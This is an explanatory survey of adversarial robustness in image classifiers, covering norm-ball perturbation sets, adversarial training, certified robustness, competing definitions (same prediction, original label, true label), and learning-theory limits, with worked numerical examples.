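# Which small input changes should a classifier ignore? Definitions of worst-case robustness

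## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose we give a 3 to a classifier that reads handwritten digits, then change the picture in one of three ways. We could add faint noise to every pixel, rotate the picture by a few degrees, or redraw a few pixels on the left so that the open curves close and the 3 becomes an 8. A good classifier should still answer "3" after the noise or the rotation, but "8" after the redrawing. People can easily make this distinction by looking at the pictures, but it is hard to write a general rule that covers the noise and the rotation but not the redrawn digit, and researchers have proposed several rival rules.

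A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three in a colour picture), so a classifier is a function $f$ from such lists to labels. The *true label* of an input is the class it really belongs to, which in practice means the one careful human judges agree on. The *true labelling function* maps each input to its true label. A *perturbation* is a change to an input, written as $\delta = x' - x$, where $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the changed one. The *perturbation set* is the set of changed inputs that a definition of robustness allows for a given starting input, and the question is which inputs belong in it.

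*The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), describes the set of changes using a family of admissible operations on the image. The changes can therefore be rotations, each specified by an angle, or pixel noise, specified by a list of pixel differences.

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a classifier err. Many authors use the phrase more narrowly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, reserves it for a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one. The wider sense is more useful here because an attacker need not start from an existing picture.

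### Measuring the size of a change

Most of the research measures perturbations with an $L_p$ norm. Suppose a picture has four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and someone changes it from (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The perturbation is $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$, and each of the four common norms gives it a different size.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
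|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of pixels that change | 2 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| $L_2$ | straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 |

For $p \geq 1$, the general formula is $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and $L_\infty$ is its limit as $p$ grows. $L_0$ is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count, but it is still called one.

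A *norm ball* is the set of all perturbations up to a chosen size, called the *radius* and usually written $\epsilon$. In an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1, every pixel can change by up to 0.1 at once. In an $L_0$ ball of radius 2, at most two pixels can change, but by any amount.

The choice of norm matters a good deal on real photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $L_2$ radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to ten pixels, 25 to a hundred, or 8 to a thousand, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A glaring dot and a faint tint over a thousand pixels therefore count as equally large. Norm balls are easy to define and search, but researchers dispute whether they capture the right changes.

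### A chosen change against a random one

The question became pressing in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They assumed, plausibly, that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", so they expected a network that classifies well to be stable under small changes. To look for exceptions, they took a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and searched for the perturbation $r$ with the smallest $L_2$ norm such that $f(x + r) = l$, keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a neural network, so they used an approximate optimiser.

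For every network and sample it tested, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found a misclassified picture that a person could hardly tell from the original. The image network AlexNet labelled one set of photographs correctly, but labelled them all "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper named such pictures adversarial examples. Some of them also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different pictures, so a quirk of one training run is unlikely to be the cause.

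Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. One small digit network misclassified 2.0% of the test digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 on every pixel raised the error to 2.2%, while perturbations of about the same average size that the optimiser had chosen for that network raised it to 100%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

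Average-case robustness concerns how often a classifier errs under random perturbations, while worst-case robustness concerns whether any perturbation in the perturbation set makes it err, however rare that perturbation is. The usual measure of worst-case robustness is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs for which the classifier predicts the original label under every perturbation in the set.

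A linear classifier shows why the two differ so much. It adds up the pixels with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and classifies the input by the sign of the total. The shortest path to its decision boundary runs along $w$ and has length $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is nearly at right angles to $w$, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a random step goes towards the boundary, and the step has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer to cross it. Fawzi and colleagues report that theorists have proved the same scaling, with high probability, for nonlinear classifiers. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is 28 for a digit of 784 pixels and nearly 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

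If the attacker can search only a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. An attacker limited to one percent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the smallest possible one, which may still be hard to see on a large photograph.

### Why three fields took it up

Security researchers had already been working on the problem from the attacker's side. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors, which face opponents who adapt. Spammers, for example, obscure telltale words or pad their messages with words from legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance between the attacker's modified sample and the original malicious one, and measured how well classifiers performed as that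 distance grew.

They thought no single distance would suit every application and argued that the distance should reflect the effort or cost of the manipulation. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Someone hiding malware in a PDF file can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any. On this view, the perturbation set contains the changes an attacker can feasibly make, whether or not a viewer would notice them.

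Vision scientists cared about what the networks had learned. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took the 2013 results to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, and added that linear classifiers have the same problem. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the worry with a toy task in which each picture shows either a vertical or a horizontal stripe. Pictures with vertical stripes are also brighter by an amount too small to see, and the others are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can get every picture right using only the brightness, but then a tiny shift in brightness flips its answer. A classifier that uses the stripe's direction changes its answer only when the stripe turns. The toy task shows how perfect test accuracy and extreme fragility can go together, but it cannot show that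 real networks rely on hidden cues, because its designers put the cue there.

Funders of AI safety valued robustness research as a test of whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, explained this most fully when it recommended $100,000 for Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr's machine learning security research at Stanford. It considered such work, which probes worst-case performance, a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. It also recommended $1,430,000 over three years to MIT for Aleksander Mądry's research on adversarial robustness and $330,000 to Carnegie Mellon for Zico Kolter's, both "as a means to improve AI safety". A contract for $2,351 paid the technology costs of four researchers studying what Open Philanthropy called "unforeseen adversaries".

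By 2025 funding had moved towards language models. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes exercises in which one team tries to make a system follow a safety specification with very high reliability and another team looks for edge cases that break it. The funder considered such testing necessary to make catastrophic failure unlikely. The perturbation set is almost absent from this description, but the interest in the worst case remains.

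### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy for harmful perturbations is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea, *adversarial training*, its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $y$ for the label that comes with $x$, and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that causes the highest loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep this highest loss small.

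To attack the inner problem, they used *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the norm ball and moves each pixel a small step brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss. If the result is outside the ball, PGD projects it back to the nearest point inside. It then repeats these two steps from the new point. (Biggio and colleagues' attack also alternated steps and projections.) Adversarial training runs this search on the training pictures as the network learns, and fits the network to the altered pictures it finds.

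In 2017 this gave 89% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks in the test suite. These figures are now dated. The method needs someone to supply $S$, which matters for later results. Mądry and colleagues used $L_\infty$ balls, and said that more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for future research.

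The search can also miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence, but not proof, that gradient-based attacks will not find anything much worse. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search overlooked a better perturbation. Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

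### Certificates

A *certificate* guarantees that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction. Exact methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists for a given classifier, input and radius. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no result, and they sometimes give no result even when the classifier is safe.

One conservative method bounds how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the top label's score exceeds every other label's by at least 2 points, and none of these gaps can shrink by more than 4 points per unit of distance. Then no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the top label. For a long time, such bounds were too loose to be useful on large networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed a network around the bound and scaled it to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs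 in a thousand classes.

*Randomized smoothing* takes another route. It builds a new classifier out of an old one: add Gaussian noise to the input many times, run the old classifier on each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. If the old classifier gives the top label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$, then Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier's answer is constant within an $L_2$ distance of

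$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a label that wins on 99% of noisy copies earns a radius of about 1.16, and one that wins on 80% earns about 0.42. (Both figures take $p_B$ to be the remainder.) Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of with certainty. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and for 12% at radius 3.

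Papers often report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does. Accuracy under attack is always at least as high as certified accuracy, because no attack can succeed where a proof rules it out. True robust accuracy lies between the two.

Closing the gap can take a lot of computation. In the annual competition for verification programs, a single task may consist of one digit classifier, one picture, one radius and a time limit, and the program must prove the property or produce a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. A successful proof covers only the set of inputs in the task, so an $L_2$ certificate for small pixel changes gives no guarantee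 for a rotation that falls outside the ball. The proof also does not establish that the prediction is correct. A smoothed classifier that mistakes a 3 for a 5 can have a large certified radius for "5".

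## Same prediction, original label or true label: three definitions

A perturbation set defines which changed inputs an attacker may use, but not what the classifier should do with them. Suppose the set around the handwritten 3 includes the redrawn version that is now an 8. We might want the classifier to give the same answer it gave for the original picture, to give the original picture's label, "3", or to answer "8". Researchers have called all three requirements robustness. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing them has led to claims that only seem contradictory.

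Let $f$ be the classifier, $c$ the true labelling function and $U(x)$ the perturbation set of an input $x$. The set includes $x$ itself, because an attacker can always leave an input alone. Each definition puts a different condition on every $x'$ in $U(x)$:

| Definition | Condition | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction (stability) | $f(x') = f(x)$ | prediction change |
| Original label | $f(x') = c(x)$ | corrupted instance, constant-in-the-ball |
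| True label | $f(x') = c(x')$ | error region, exact-in-the-ball |

The other names come from two papers that tried to sort out the literature. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) named the definitions after what counts as a successful attack: a changed prediction, a wrong answer about the instance the attacker corrupted, or an input pushed into the region where the classifier errs. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) used balls as perturbation sets, hence the "in-the-ball" names. The "constant-in-the-ball" formula compares $f(x')$ with $c(x)$, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer all over the ball fails it, although the name sounds like stability.

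Most benchmarks use the original-label definition. The *robust error* is then the probability that a random input has at least one changed version on which the classifier misses the original label:

$$R(f) = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in U(x) : f(x') \neq c(x)\big]$$

Robust accuracy is $1 - R(f)$. Replacing $c(x)$ in $R(f)$ with $f(x)$ gives the error rate for stability, and replacing it with $c(x')$ gives the error rate for the true-label definition. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes that robust error is never below ordinary error and that the two are equal when the radius is zero.

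### One input on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the true label is + for numbers from 0 upward and − for numbers below 0. The input is 0.15 and the radius is 0.2, so the attacker can choose any number from −0.05 to 0.35. The true label is + for most of that interval, but − for the numbers below 0.

| Classifier | Same prediction | Original label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | fails | fails | passes |
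| Always + | passes | passes | fails |
| Always − | passes | fails | fails |

The perfect classifier correctly switches from + to − as the input crosses 0, but the switch breaks stability, and − is not the original label. A classifier that always answers + is stable and always gives the original label, but it is wrong about every number from −0.05 up to 0. A classifier that always answers − is also stable, so stability alone does not require the original input to be classified correctly.

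The perfect classifier often does better when robust error is averaged over many inputs. If the inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1, a fifth of them are within 0.2 of the boundary, so the perfect classifier's robust error is 20%, against 50% for always answering +. But if the inputs lie evenly between −0.15 and 0.45, the perfect classifier has a robust error of 58%, against 25% for always answering +. Under the true-label definition, the perfect classifier has an error of zero in both cases.

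The same thing happens with very simple functions of bits, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis. Let the true label be "yes" when three particular bits are all 1, draw the bits at random, and let the attacker flip one. A classifier that always answers "no" has a robust error of 1/8, because it errs only on the pattern 111. The true function has a robust error of 1/2, because one flip can change its answer on four of the eight patterns: 111 and the three with a single 0.

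### Stability and correctness

Some researchers still want robustness to mean stability. In *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) argue that robustness and accuracy are separate goals, and that people should define each one separately before asking whether they conflict. They accept that a constant classifier is then maximally robust. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) differ mostly in terminology. They agree that a constant classifier is perfectly stable, but they call a classifier "robust" only if it is also correct on the unchanged input.

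Their "robust" is equivalent to the original-label definition. Because $x$ belongs to its own perturbation set, a classifier gives the original label throughout the set exactly when it classifies $x$ correctly and its prediction never changes within the set. For a single decision tree, one can check both conditions at once by finding every leaf that the attacker can make the input reach. If all of these leaves have the same label, the prediction is stable, and if that label is also the true label of $x$, the tree is robust at $x$.

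Separating the two parts also helps with a puzzle in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), where the classifier gets the original input wrong but a neighbour right. It seems odd to call the neighbour an adversarial example, and the paper raises the question of whether the original should count as one instead. Stability counts the change of answer as a failure even though it corrected a mistake. Under the original-label definition, the original input has already failed, because the attacker need not change anything. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise treats the zero perturbation as adversarial whenever the classifier gets the original input wrong.

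Liu has a formula that links the quantities when each input undergoes one specified perturbation, instead of the worst one in a set. For two equally common classes, let $A$ be the accuracy on unchanged inputs and $A^*$ the share of predictions that stay the same. The share of changed inputs that still receive the original label is then

$$\tilde{A} = A A^* + (1 - A)(1 - A^*)$$

Here $AA^*$ is the share of predictions that are right and stay right, and $(1-A)(1-A^*)$ is the share that change from wrong to right. Multiplying assumes that right and wrong predictions change equally often, which is doubtful if mistakes cluster near the decision boundary. With 90% accuracy and 80% stability, the formula gives 74%. A worst-case attacker would leave the wrong predictions unchanged, which would lower the figure to 72%.

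### When the definitions agree, and what they cost to measure

If the true label is constant on $U(x)$, so that $c(x') = c(x)$ for every $x'$ in $U(x)$, the original-label and true-label definitions are equivalent. If the classifier is also right about $x$, stability is equivalent to both. Diochnos and colleagues think these two assumptions are reasonable for some problems, such as tiny changes to pictures that a classifier already classifies correctly, but not in general.

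Tibo and colleagues prove a bound for cases where the assumptions nearly hold. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of inputs, and a perturbation changes the true label on 2% of inputs and the prediction on 5%. The classifier then gives the perturbed input's true label at least 95 − 2 − 5 = 88% of the time. Stability is therefore a useful stand-in for the true-label definition, as long as label changes are rare.

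Labels cost money, so a stand-in for the true-label definition is attractive. The same-prediction definition needs no labels, and the original-label definition needs one per test input, which a standard dataset already supplies. The true-label definition needs the label of every input in the perturbation set, and for real-valued inputs there are infinitely many. Searching the whole set for a failure is hard under any of the definitions. Diochnos and colleagues therefore define robustness by the true label and treat the other definitions as possible approximations when $c(x')$ is unknown. This seems sensible, provided someone checks the approximation.

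In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made such a check on CIFAR-10. They attacked their best classifier within an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and showed people pictures that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures. The benchmark scores against the original label, so a classifier that matched human judgement would get only about 90%. Their classifier got 74%, which suggests that more than half of its failures were real mistakes. Using the original label in place of the true one was tolerable at that accuracy, but the approximation gets worse as classifiers approach 90%.

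Another option, used in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, is to count a perturbation as adversarial only if it preserves the true label. The perfect classifier then passes at 0.15 on the line. So does the classifier that always answers +, because the definition excludes the inputs below 0. This definition removes the unfair penalty, but it also misses cases where a classifier keeps its answer when it should change it.

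Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, let the radius vary instead. They prove that a fixed radius can give very bad results even when a clear gap separates the classes. For example, if half the data is at −0.1, labelled −, and half is at 0.1, labelled +, a classifier with its threshold at 0 makes no errors. With a radius of 0.09, it has no robust error either. With a radius of 0.11, the attacker can move either input across 0, so its robust error is 100%. No classifier can then do better than 50%, because the attacker can move both inputs to the same points near 0. A constant classifier achieves that 50%, so it is optimal to ignore the input.

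Under their alternative, a classifier must label $x$ correctly and give the same label throughout the largest ball around $x$ where the best possible classifier's label doesn't change. For the point at 0.15 on the line, the radius would shrink from 0.2 to 0.15. The best possible classifier is unknown in practice, so any practical version has to estimate these radii from data.

### Whether a learner can succeed

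Learning theorists study how many labelled examples a learner needs. In the standard model, *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), the examples are random draws from an unknown distribution, and some function in a known class labels them. The learner must output a classifier that has low error with high probability, whatever the distribution. This is possible if the class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

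*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) proves a similar result for robust learning under the original-label definition. It covers every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set, but the learner may have to be *improper*, meaning that it outputs a classifier from outside the class. The paper constructs a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 for which no amount of data is enough if the learner must output a classifier from the class. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the number of examples the improper method needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduced this to a number proportional to the VC dimension divided by the permitted error, however many changes the attacker can choose from.

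Under the true-label definition, by contrast, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the attacker can flip even one bit, no learner can succeed for every distribution unless the class is trivial, meaning it has at most two functions and they differ on every input. In their simplest example, the true label of a string of bits is either always the first bit or always the second, and these two bits are always equal in the data. No number of examples can reveal which bit determines the label, though this doesn't affect ordinary accuracy. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the two candidate functions disagree. Any prediction there is wrong for one of them, so the classifier's robust error, averaged over the two, is at least 50%.

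The thesis explains the contrast by the information the learner gets from the examples. Under the original-label definition, the label of $x$ is correct for every input in $U(x)$, so the learner can copy that label onto every changed input and train on the enlarged sample. Under the true-label definition, the learner would need labels for inputs it has never seen.

The original-label definition does not make the two-bit problem easy. When no function in the class is perfectly robust, the positive theorem only guarantees an error close to that of the best function in the class. A function that reads a single bit always changes its output when the attacker flips that bit. Every such function therefore has an original-label robust error of 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

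*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives the learner more information by letting it query whether its classifier matches the true labels throughout a ball around a training example. If this ball is as large as the attacker's, some classes become learnable under every distribution. If it is smaller, learning remains impossible for a wide variety of classes, regardless of the number of queries.

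Knowing the distribution also helps, up to a point. *Monotone conjunctions* are functions that output "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Gourdeau and colleagues show that, on random strings of $n$ bits, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than $\log n$, but not if it grows faster. The thesis also shows that against $\rho$ flips, the number of examples must grow at least about as fast as $2^{\kappa\rho}$, for any $\kappa$ below 2.

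The exponential can be seen in an example with $\rho = 10$ and two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common. Each conjunction outputs "yes" on about one random string in a million, so a sample of 300,000 will more likely than not contain only "no" labels, which fit both functions. Yet about 83% of all strings are within ten flips of a string on which the two functions disagree, because at least one of the two sets of 20 bits already contains ten or more ones.

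### How large an attack must be

Diochnos and colleagues also measured how many bits an attacker has to flip. They used the FIND-S algorithm to train classifiers on random strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts from the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops a bit whenever a "yes" example has a 0 there. When the true label depended on 20 or more bits, the 7,232 training examples almost never included a "yes", so the algorithm dropped nothing. The classifier then answered "no" to almost every string and was wrong on fewer than one in 10,000.

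With a true label that depends on 20 bits, a random string has about 50 zeros, of which about ten are among those 20. An attacker must turn all 50 zeros into ones to change the classifier's answer to "yes", but flipping those ten is enough to make the classifier wrong, because the true label becomes "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The experiments confirm this, with an average of about 50 flips under the stability and original-label definitions, and about half the number of bits that determine the true label under the true-label definition. Measuring only stability would have overestimated the number of flips needed to cause an error fivefold, because it misses changes that alter the true label but not the classifier's answer. Researchers later produced similar failures on images.

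The gap depends on the learning algorithm. The three definitions gave much closer figures for a second algorithm, which keeps its conjunctions short, except where it found the true function exactly. In that case, no attack can succeed under the true-label definition, but a few flips still change the prediction.

For any imperfect classifier of random bits, the same paper gives an upper bound on the number of flips a true-label attack needs. If the classifier errs on 1% of strings of 10,000 bits, about 117 well-chosen flips per string are enough to raise its error to 50%, and about 234 are enough to raise it to 99%. The proof uses the geometric fact that any set containing 1% of the strings grows quickly when we add all the strings within a few flips of it. The paper cautions that this result applies to uniformly random bits and does not cover photographs.

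### Inputs without a clear label

The definitions so far assume that $c(x')$ always has a value. But when a 3 has been redrawn halfway into an 8, careful judges will disagree about the digit, and even more careful judges would not resolve the disagreement. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If 70% of pictures that look exactly like this show cats, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The *Bayes error* is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs.

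Zhang and Sun argue that demanding robustness creates more label conflicts. The original-label definition assigns each input's label to every point in the ball around it. Where balls with different labels overlap, the points they share have conflicting labels, even if every original input had a clear label. The best achievable robust accuracy therefore falls as the radius grows, whatever the training method.

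Noisy labels can also change which classifier is best. Suppose half of the inputs have a 51% chance of being + and the other half have a 49% chance. The best ordinary classifier follows the majority in each half and is wrong 49% of the time, while always answering + is wrong 50% of the time. Under the original-label definition, an input near the boundary always counts as an error for the first classifier, because the attacker can obtain either answer. Once more than about 2% of the inputs are that close, the constant classifier has the lower robust error, even though it ignores the input. Chowdhury and Urner prove more generally that, with noisy labels, the best ordinary and the best robust classifier can disagree on half of the inputs even when very few lie near the boundary. The two still have nearly the same error rates, so comparing those rates would not reveal the disagreement.

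One remedy is to judge a classifier by the probabilities it outputs instead of its single best guess. A model that assigned "cat" a 70% probability for the photograph would then be exactly right. But *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) points out that a model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere is not optimal under the usual robust error, and proposes a modified error under which that model is optimal. This extends the main advantage of the true-label definition to uncertain inputs, but true probabilities are even harder to obtain than true labels.

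Some changes produce an image that shows none of the things the classifier is meant to recognise. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* requires nothing of the classifier outside the domain of legitimate inputs, so it doesn't count these changes as adversarial. This is reasonable when the result is static that nobody would act on, but less so when an attacker can submit the static and have a system treat it as a valid cheque.

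In such cases we would probably prefer the classifier to abstain. Diochnos and colleagues discuss pictures so confusing that people in a hurry might well answer "I do not know", and they mention older learning models in which the teacher sometimes cannot supply a label. Their definitions do not include abstention, but the true-label version can naturally be extended to allow it. On a changed input with a clear label, the classifier must either give that label or abstain. It must also answer most unchanged inputs that have clear labels; otherwise, a classifier that always abstained would pass.

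Suppose judges on the line cannot agree on how to label numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. A classifier that answers − below that band, + above it and abstains inside it satisfies the extended definition at 0.15, although its output changes within the ball. It is harder to decide what to require inside the band. Requiring abstention creates a new boundary between clear and unclear inputs, and judges will disagree about that boundary too. Accepting any answer avoids this problem but allows a classifier to be fully confident about a picture that people cannot read.

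## Norm balls as the definition of a small change

Same prediction, original label and true label are all requirements on a perturbation set, and most researchers take that set to be a norm ball. For an input $x$ and a radius $\epsilon$, this means:

$$U(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon\}$$

Pixels must also stay within their legal range. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a position paper by Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), says that researchers originally kept the ball small so that people could not see the changes. Mangal and colleagues accept that the ball leaves out many harmless changes, such as rotations, but still defend it, partly for practical reasons.

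### Why researchers settled on it

Anyone can check whether a changed picture is in the ball by subtracting the original and measuring the difference, without a human judge. The ball is also easy to search. Against a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst $L_\infty$ perturbation moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total drop of exactly $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ (if no pixel hits the end of its range). A neural network is roughly linear over a short distance, so PGD's small steps work well against it too.

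When a step leaves the ball, PGD needs the nearest point inside it, and each of the common norms has a simple rule for finding that point. Take the four-pixel perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) and a radius of 0.1:

| Norm | Rule | Nearest perturbation in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | cut every change back to 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) |
| $L_2$ | multiply every change by the same factor, here 0.2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0, 0) |
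| $L_1$ | reduce every change by the same amount, here 0.3, stopping at zero | (0, −0.1, 0, 0) |

For the $L_1$ ball, a short numerical search finds the right amount to shrink each pixel's change. The rule still gives the exact nearest picture within the ball when each pixel has an additional limit, as in the attacks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026). No comparable rule finds the nearest picture that people would still call a 3.

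Certificates also need an exact set of changes, and a bound on how fast a network's scores can change gives a radius within which its prediction stays the same. Mangal and colleagues describe a model that checks this certificate for each input, answers only if it covers a radius of $\epsilon$, and otherwise abstains. If an attacker has moved a picture by at most $\epsilon$ and the model answers, it would have given the original the same answer, because the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the picture it received. The attacker can still do some damage by making the model abstain.

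Finally, fixing a norm and a radius makes results comparable. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It excludes defences that behave randomly, that run an optimisation for each input or whose gradients are generally zero, because such defences often make harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them. It also accepts results from stronger attacks and lists the lowest accuracy found for each classifier.

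### Too weak and too strong

Critics say that a norm ball is both too weak and too strong as a model of an attacker. They call it too weak because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 lets each colour value change by only about 3% of its range, and a printed patch can change many values by far more. Even moving a picture sideways by one pixel takes it out of this ball if the picture has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, because some pixels then change by the whole range, about 32 times the radius.

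The norm ball is too strong a model of an attacker who stands in front of a camera, because it lets the attacker set every pixel independently. Someone who uploads a file does have that control, and can choose all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).

These faults have different consequences. If the ball includes changes that no attacker can make, a robust classifier is still safe from the changes that attackers can make, but it may be less accurate than it needed to be. If the ball leaves out changes that attackers can make, even perfect robust accuracy gives no assurance against them. The same ball can have both faults. For example, a ball that lets every pixel change by up to 3% leaves out a sticker that completely changes part of what a camera sees, yet it includes small adjustments to all the other pixels, which a person with a sticker cannot make.

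Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness within a small ball is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. If so, leaving some attacks out of the ball is no objection, since nobody claims that passing the test is enough. They also argue that failing the test reveals a flaw in the model, because if a perturbation that means nothing to a person changes the prediction, the model must be relying on a feature it should ignore. This seems to be their best argument, because it holds even if no attacker exists.

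The norm-ball test assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Otherwise even a perfect classifier fails. Whether safety requires passing the test depends on who controls the input. Random changes of the same size are rarely the worst perturbation, so a classifier that gets its images from a camera nobody can tamper with might be safe enough without passing. The case for requiring a pass is much stronger for a service that accepts uploaded files.

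Mangal and colleagues also call $L_p$ robustness the "bedrock" for robustness to other changes. The claim is partly about methods. The pictures produced by rotating an image by up to 10 degrees do not form a norm ball around it, but the rotation angles form the interval from −10 to 10, which is a one-dimensional ball. Researchers can therefore adapt tools built for pixel changes to search over the angle or certify a range of angles. That helps, but they still have to decide that rotations matter and build the defence for them.

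They also cite findings that robustness to small pixel changes improves robustness to other kinds of change, though this isn't true of every kind. Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, while the three with $L_\infty$ robustness got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. But adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

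A broader hope is that robust classifiers categorize things as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 4/255. They took two classifiers at a time and adjusted an image generator's input until the two confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it, whereas a person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

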